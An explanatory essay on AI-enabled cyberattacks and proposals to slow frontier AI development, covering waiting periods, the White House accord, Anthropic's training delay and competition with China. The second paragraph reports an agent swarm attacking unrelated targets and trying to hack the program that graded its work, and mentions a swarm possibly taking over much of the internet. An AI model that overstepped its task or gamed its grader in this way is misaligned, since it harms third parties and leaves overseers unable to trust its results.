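A small group of attackers can do damage that once took many people. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency found the methods familiar but faster and cheaper, and thought good security would stop nearly all of them. In December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

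AI agents have also attacked systems without being told to. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded its work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

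Only an attack that did lasting damage would slow research much. If hackers shut down all of a laboratory's computers for a month, the laboratory would lose a twelfth of its computing for the year. Destroying large power transformers would be worse, since replacements take two to three years to arrive.

Precautions may delay research more than the attacks themselves do. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety work, and is moving more than a hundred other employees. It has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. These measures take up staff time and computing power that could otherwise have gone toward the next model.

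### Deliberate limits

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

Amodei took up the idea of a pause in September. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use the extra time to study real problems. He believes that one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having democratic countries agree on limits, and then seeking agreement with countries such as China.

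The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight: companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and make a committee of the board responsible for fixing problems. None of this limits how fast they improve their models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police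 yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would directly affect the speed of AI development. Governments could block the training of a model they considered too dangerous. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few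 months apart.

A wait costs less time than it seems to, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a company must wait w days before using a new model that makes research k times as fast. The work it does during the wait would have taken only w/k days with the new model, so the time lost is

w · (1 − 1/k).

A 60-day wait sets research back by 10 days if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, and by 30 days if it makes research twice as fast.

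Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The simple formula gives the same result if the delayed AI model would have made research about 6 percent faster. If it would have made research 50 percent faster, the formula gives 14 days.

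A wait after every new model slows progress more than a single wait, because the delays add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence using the AI Futures Project's model.

| Wait before each new model helps with research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
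|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement adds little evidence. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

The longer wait would also keep rounds of improvement from shrinking to days, because a 60-day minimum allows only about six a year. If each round doubled the efficiency of AI software, efficiency would still rise 64-fold in a year, but not within a few weeks. A 14-day minimum would hardly limit progress, because it allows 26 rounds a year, which at the same rate would be a 67-million-fold gain. The rule would need a strict definition of a new model, because a company could otherwise divide one large improvement into many small ones.

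Several critics find these limits inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland wants to pause AI research immediately and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

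Others doubt that outsiders can check what Anthropic has promised. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic had already told investors in a filing about a delay of more than a month in October. The filing makes it more likely that the delay is real, since false statements to investors carry legal risks. Embedded evaluators might help, but Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

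### Why restraint may not hold

Competition between countries is the usual argument against slowing down. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said when he signed the accord, and he doubted there would be a second place. A government that believes this will be reluctant to hold back its own companies.

ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that the United States has more room than this implies. Its author adds about two months to China's seven-month lag because American companies often keep their best models private at first. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait would fit within that lead. The delay would also leave Chinese companies with fewer new American models to learn from. The author estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had no American work to follow. Competition is a much better argument against the many years of slowdown that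 Lifland thinks necessary than against a short delay, which is why he wants an agreement with China.

Companies can also move work to places with fewer rules. Chinese laboratories already rent computers abroad, and an American developer refused by one county can try another. But opponents have organised in 49 states, and a project that moves can end up at the back of another queue for electricity.

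Money might win over some opponents. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs at least $40 billion. If its owner split 1 percent of that among the residents of a county of 50,000 people, each would receive $8,000. The payment would address complaints about bills better than complaints about noise or water. Medical advances could win wider support for AI, though most of the benefit would reach patients only after clinical trials.

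Research inside an AI company needs much less public consent than using the results does. A new model can start helping its developers before any customer has heard of it. But a drug it suggests needs patients and a regulator's approval, and a machine it designs needs a factory and buyers. A law requiring longer testing before release would therefore delay public use of new models, but research inside the companies could continue. This is why ChinaTalk's author doesn't count such release delays as pacing.

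Rules about research itself could have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation might lead companies to keep human researchers even after AI could do the work as cheaply. Existing models could meanwhile spread through the economy. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, which discusses the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint American and Chinese pause, argues that current AI could drive years of innovation even if work on stronger models stopped.

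Governments may act too late for either kind of rule to matter. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, although Democrats take control of Congress in January and their leaders support a bill. If they took a year to pass one and AI kept improving at twice its old pace, AI would by then have advanced as much as it used to in two years.

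Public resistance to using AI could still affect the laboratories by reducing their income. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Its spending on compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion a quarter and growing fourfold a year, so without money from customers or new investors, the $81 billion would last less than a year.
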